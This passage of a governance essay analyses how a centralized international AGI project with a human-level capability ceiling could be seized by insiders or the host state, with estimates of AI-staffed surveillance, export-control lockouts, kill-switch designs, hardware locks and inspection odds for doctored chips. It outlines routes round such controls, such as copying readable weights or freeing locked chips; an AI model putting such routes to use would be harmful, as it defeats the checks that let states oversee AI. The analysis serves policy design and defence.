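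The project might be powerful even compared with one of its member governments, which Finke thinks makes it an unusual thing for a government to want. He expects the signatories to be able to keep restricting the project together, though a single worried government might not be able to.

### What there is to seize at human level

*AGI and World Government* describes how the first AGI project could become a world government. The project's board would decide what values and instructions the AI followed. The AI would soon lead to superintelligence, which might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other power. A ceiling at human level would prevent the step to superintelligence. The people in charge would still have a very large number of tireless AI workers, but no system that could outthink the rest of humanity's experts and their machines combined.

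Even AI models that are no more than tireless employees are dangerous, because they could replace the people rulers have always needed to carry out their orders. Those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, for example, a KGB special unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A model might also refuse, but its developers could train it not to.

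East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people. Watching 340 million Americans at the same rate would take 1.9 million staff. A model can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so 450,000 copies could do the job. If each copy needs one H100, which is only a guess, they would use about two thirds of the chips in a gigawatt data centre. The copies could read messages and write reports but not make arrests. Replacing soldiers would also require drones and robots, which take time to build and which other countries might notice.

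Some of this danger exists already. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos will spread to other companies and eventually to open models. A small group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment without overwhelming force. The same spread would also give the country's defenders better tools, which an exclusive project might keep from them.

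The capability gap between the project and everyone else matters, as does the height of the ceiling. If the same ceiling applies to everyone, a government under attack can defend itself with models as good as the attacker's. If the project works at human level and everyone else has to stay far below it, people inside the project have an advantage that nobody outside can match. Davidson and Hadshar suggest narrowing the gap by limiting the project to the main training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

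A ceiling limits how capable the project's models are, but not what people use them for. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* keeps its oversight board out of strategic decisions so that the board doesn't become too powerful, and it leaves the wider concentration of power outside its scope. This is a reasonable limit for a safety board, but it means somebody else has to watch how officials use the models. They would need good records of what each copy of a model was doing, because 450,000 copies working as spies would take up only 4.5% of capacity in a project with ten million chips.

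The danger rises sharply when members lift the ceiling, because superintelligence becomes possible again and there is no rival developer to balance whoever gets it first. But a group willing to break the treaty and seize the project could also ignore the ceiling, so it would not have to wait for a vote to lift it. The group would have the chips, the best existing model and perhaps many of the researchers. If the next training run took 100 days, everyone else would have about that long to stop it.

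### If the host state takes over

The government of the country that hosts the data centres is best placed to seize them. MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of them after the project has created AGI. It might not need soldiers, since an order like the export controls that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models earlier in 2026 could lock the other founders out of the American half of the project.

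MacAskill's rule that half the project's computing power must be outside the United States would not leave the two sides equal, because it covers only the project's own data centres. Suppose the project owns a share x of the world's computing power and the rest is distributed as it is now, with about 75% in the United States. After a seizure, the share on American soil would be

0.5x + 0.75(1 − x)

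If x is 40%, that is 65%. The other eight founders would share the project's remaining 20% and keep whatever they already owned. The foreign half would still be useful because it could keep the same models running outside American control and give the other founders leverage. But it would not stop the United States from training a larger model alone.

Splitting the key to the model weights works only before the host acts. Once the founders have unlocked a model to run in an American data centre, refusing later achieves little, because the host can try to copy the readable weights from the machines. The founders could run their best model only abroad, but the United States would be unlikely to pay for half the project on those terms. Votes, inspections and the promises not to nationalise that Bostrom wants the host government to repeat from time to time also help mainly before a seizure. They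 can give warning of one and make it politically damaging, but cannot reverse it.

A kill switch might still work afterwards, depending on its design. If the chips run until they receive an order to stop, the host can block the order by cutting the cable. If they run only while they keep receiving permission, as in Bostrom's scheme, cutting the cable turns them off. To use them again, the host would have to remove the locks, but it would have the machines in its possession and nobody to interrupt it.

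Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that could resist this. A separate processor on each device would enforce the rules, and the device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the member states. A country that could make its own chips might still leave by producing chips without these locks, but the other members would have time to react.

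Some attacks need very few chips, however. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one new device in every thousand. The chance that they catch at least one of n doctored devices is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of discovery is 63% for 1,000 devices, about 10% for 100 and 0.1% for one. A host would need a large number to train a forbidden model, and would run a real risk of discovery, but it might need only one to copy out the weights.

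A host that secretly found a flaw in the locks could also free its own chips and then refuse to sign any change to everyone else's rules, leaving it the only country able to ignore the ceiling. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable for states to verify one another's conduct without automatic locks. If one state cheated, the others could respond at once. That is a sensible way to keep a balance between states with similar resources, but it would help eight allies less if they faced a host with most of the world's chips.

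The countries that control the switches could abuse them too. Once hospitals and banks depended on the data centres, those countries could use the threat of turning them off as blackmail. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that nobody could shut down a country's chips unless all of those states agreed. But if the host is one of them, it can license its own chips, and the switch no longer protects anyone from the host. To work against a seizure, the system would have to ignore the host's licences, but that would give the allies power over data centres on American soil, which the United States might well refuse.

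The MAGIC proposal suggests Singapore as a neutral host. Singapore is unlikely to try to rule the world, but it could not defend the site against a larger country that did.

If governments want safeguards like these, they should install them while the ceiling is still at human level, when the host has less to gain from resisting. They could also require a successful test before any vote to raise the ceiling. The other founders would withhold permission from the American data centres for an hour, and if the machines kept running, the ceiling would not be raised.
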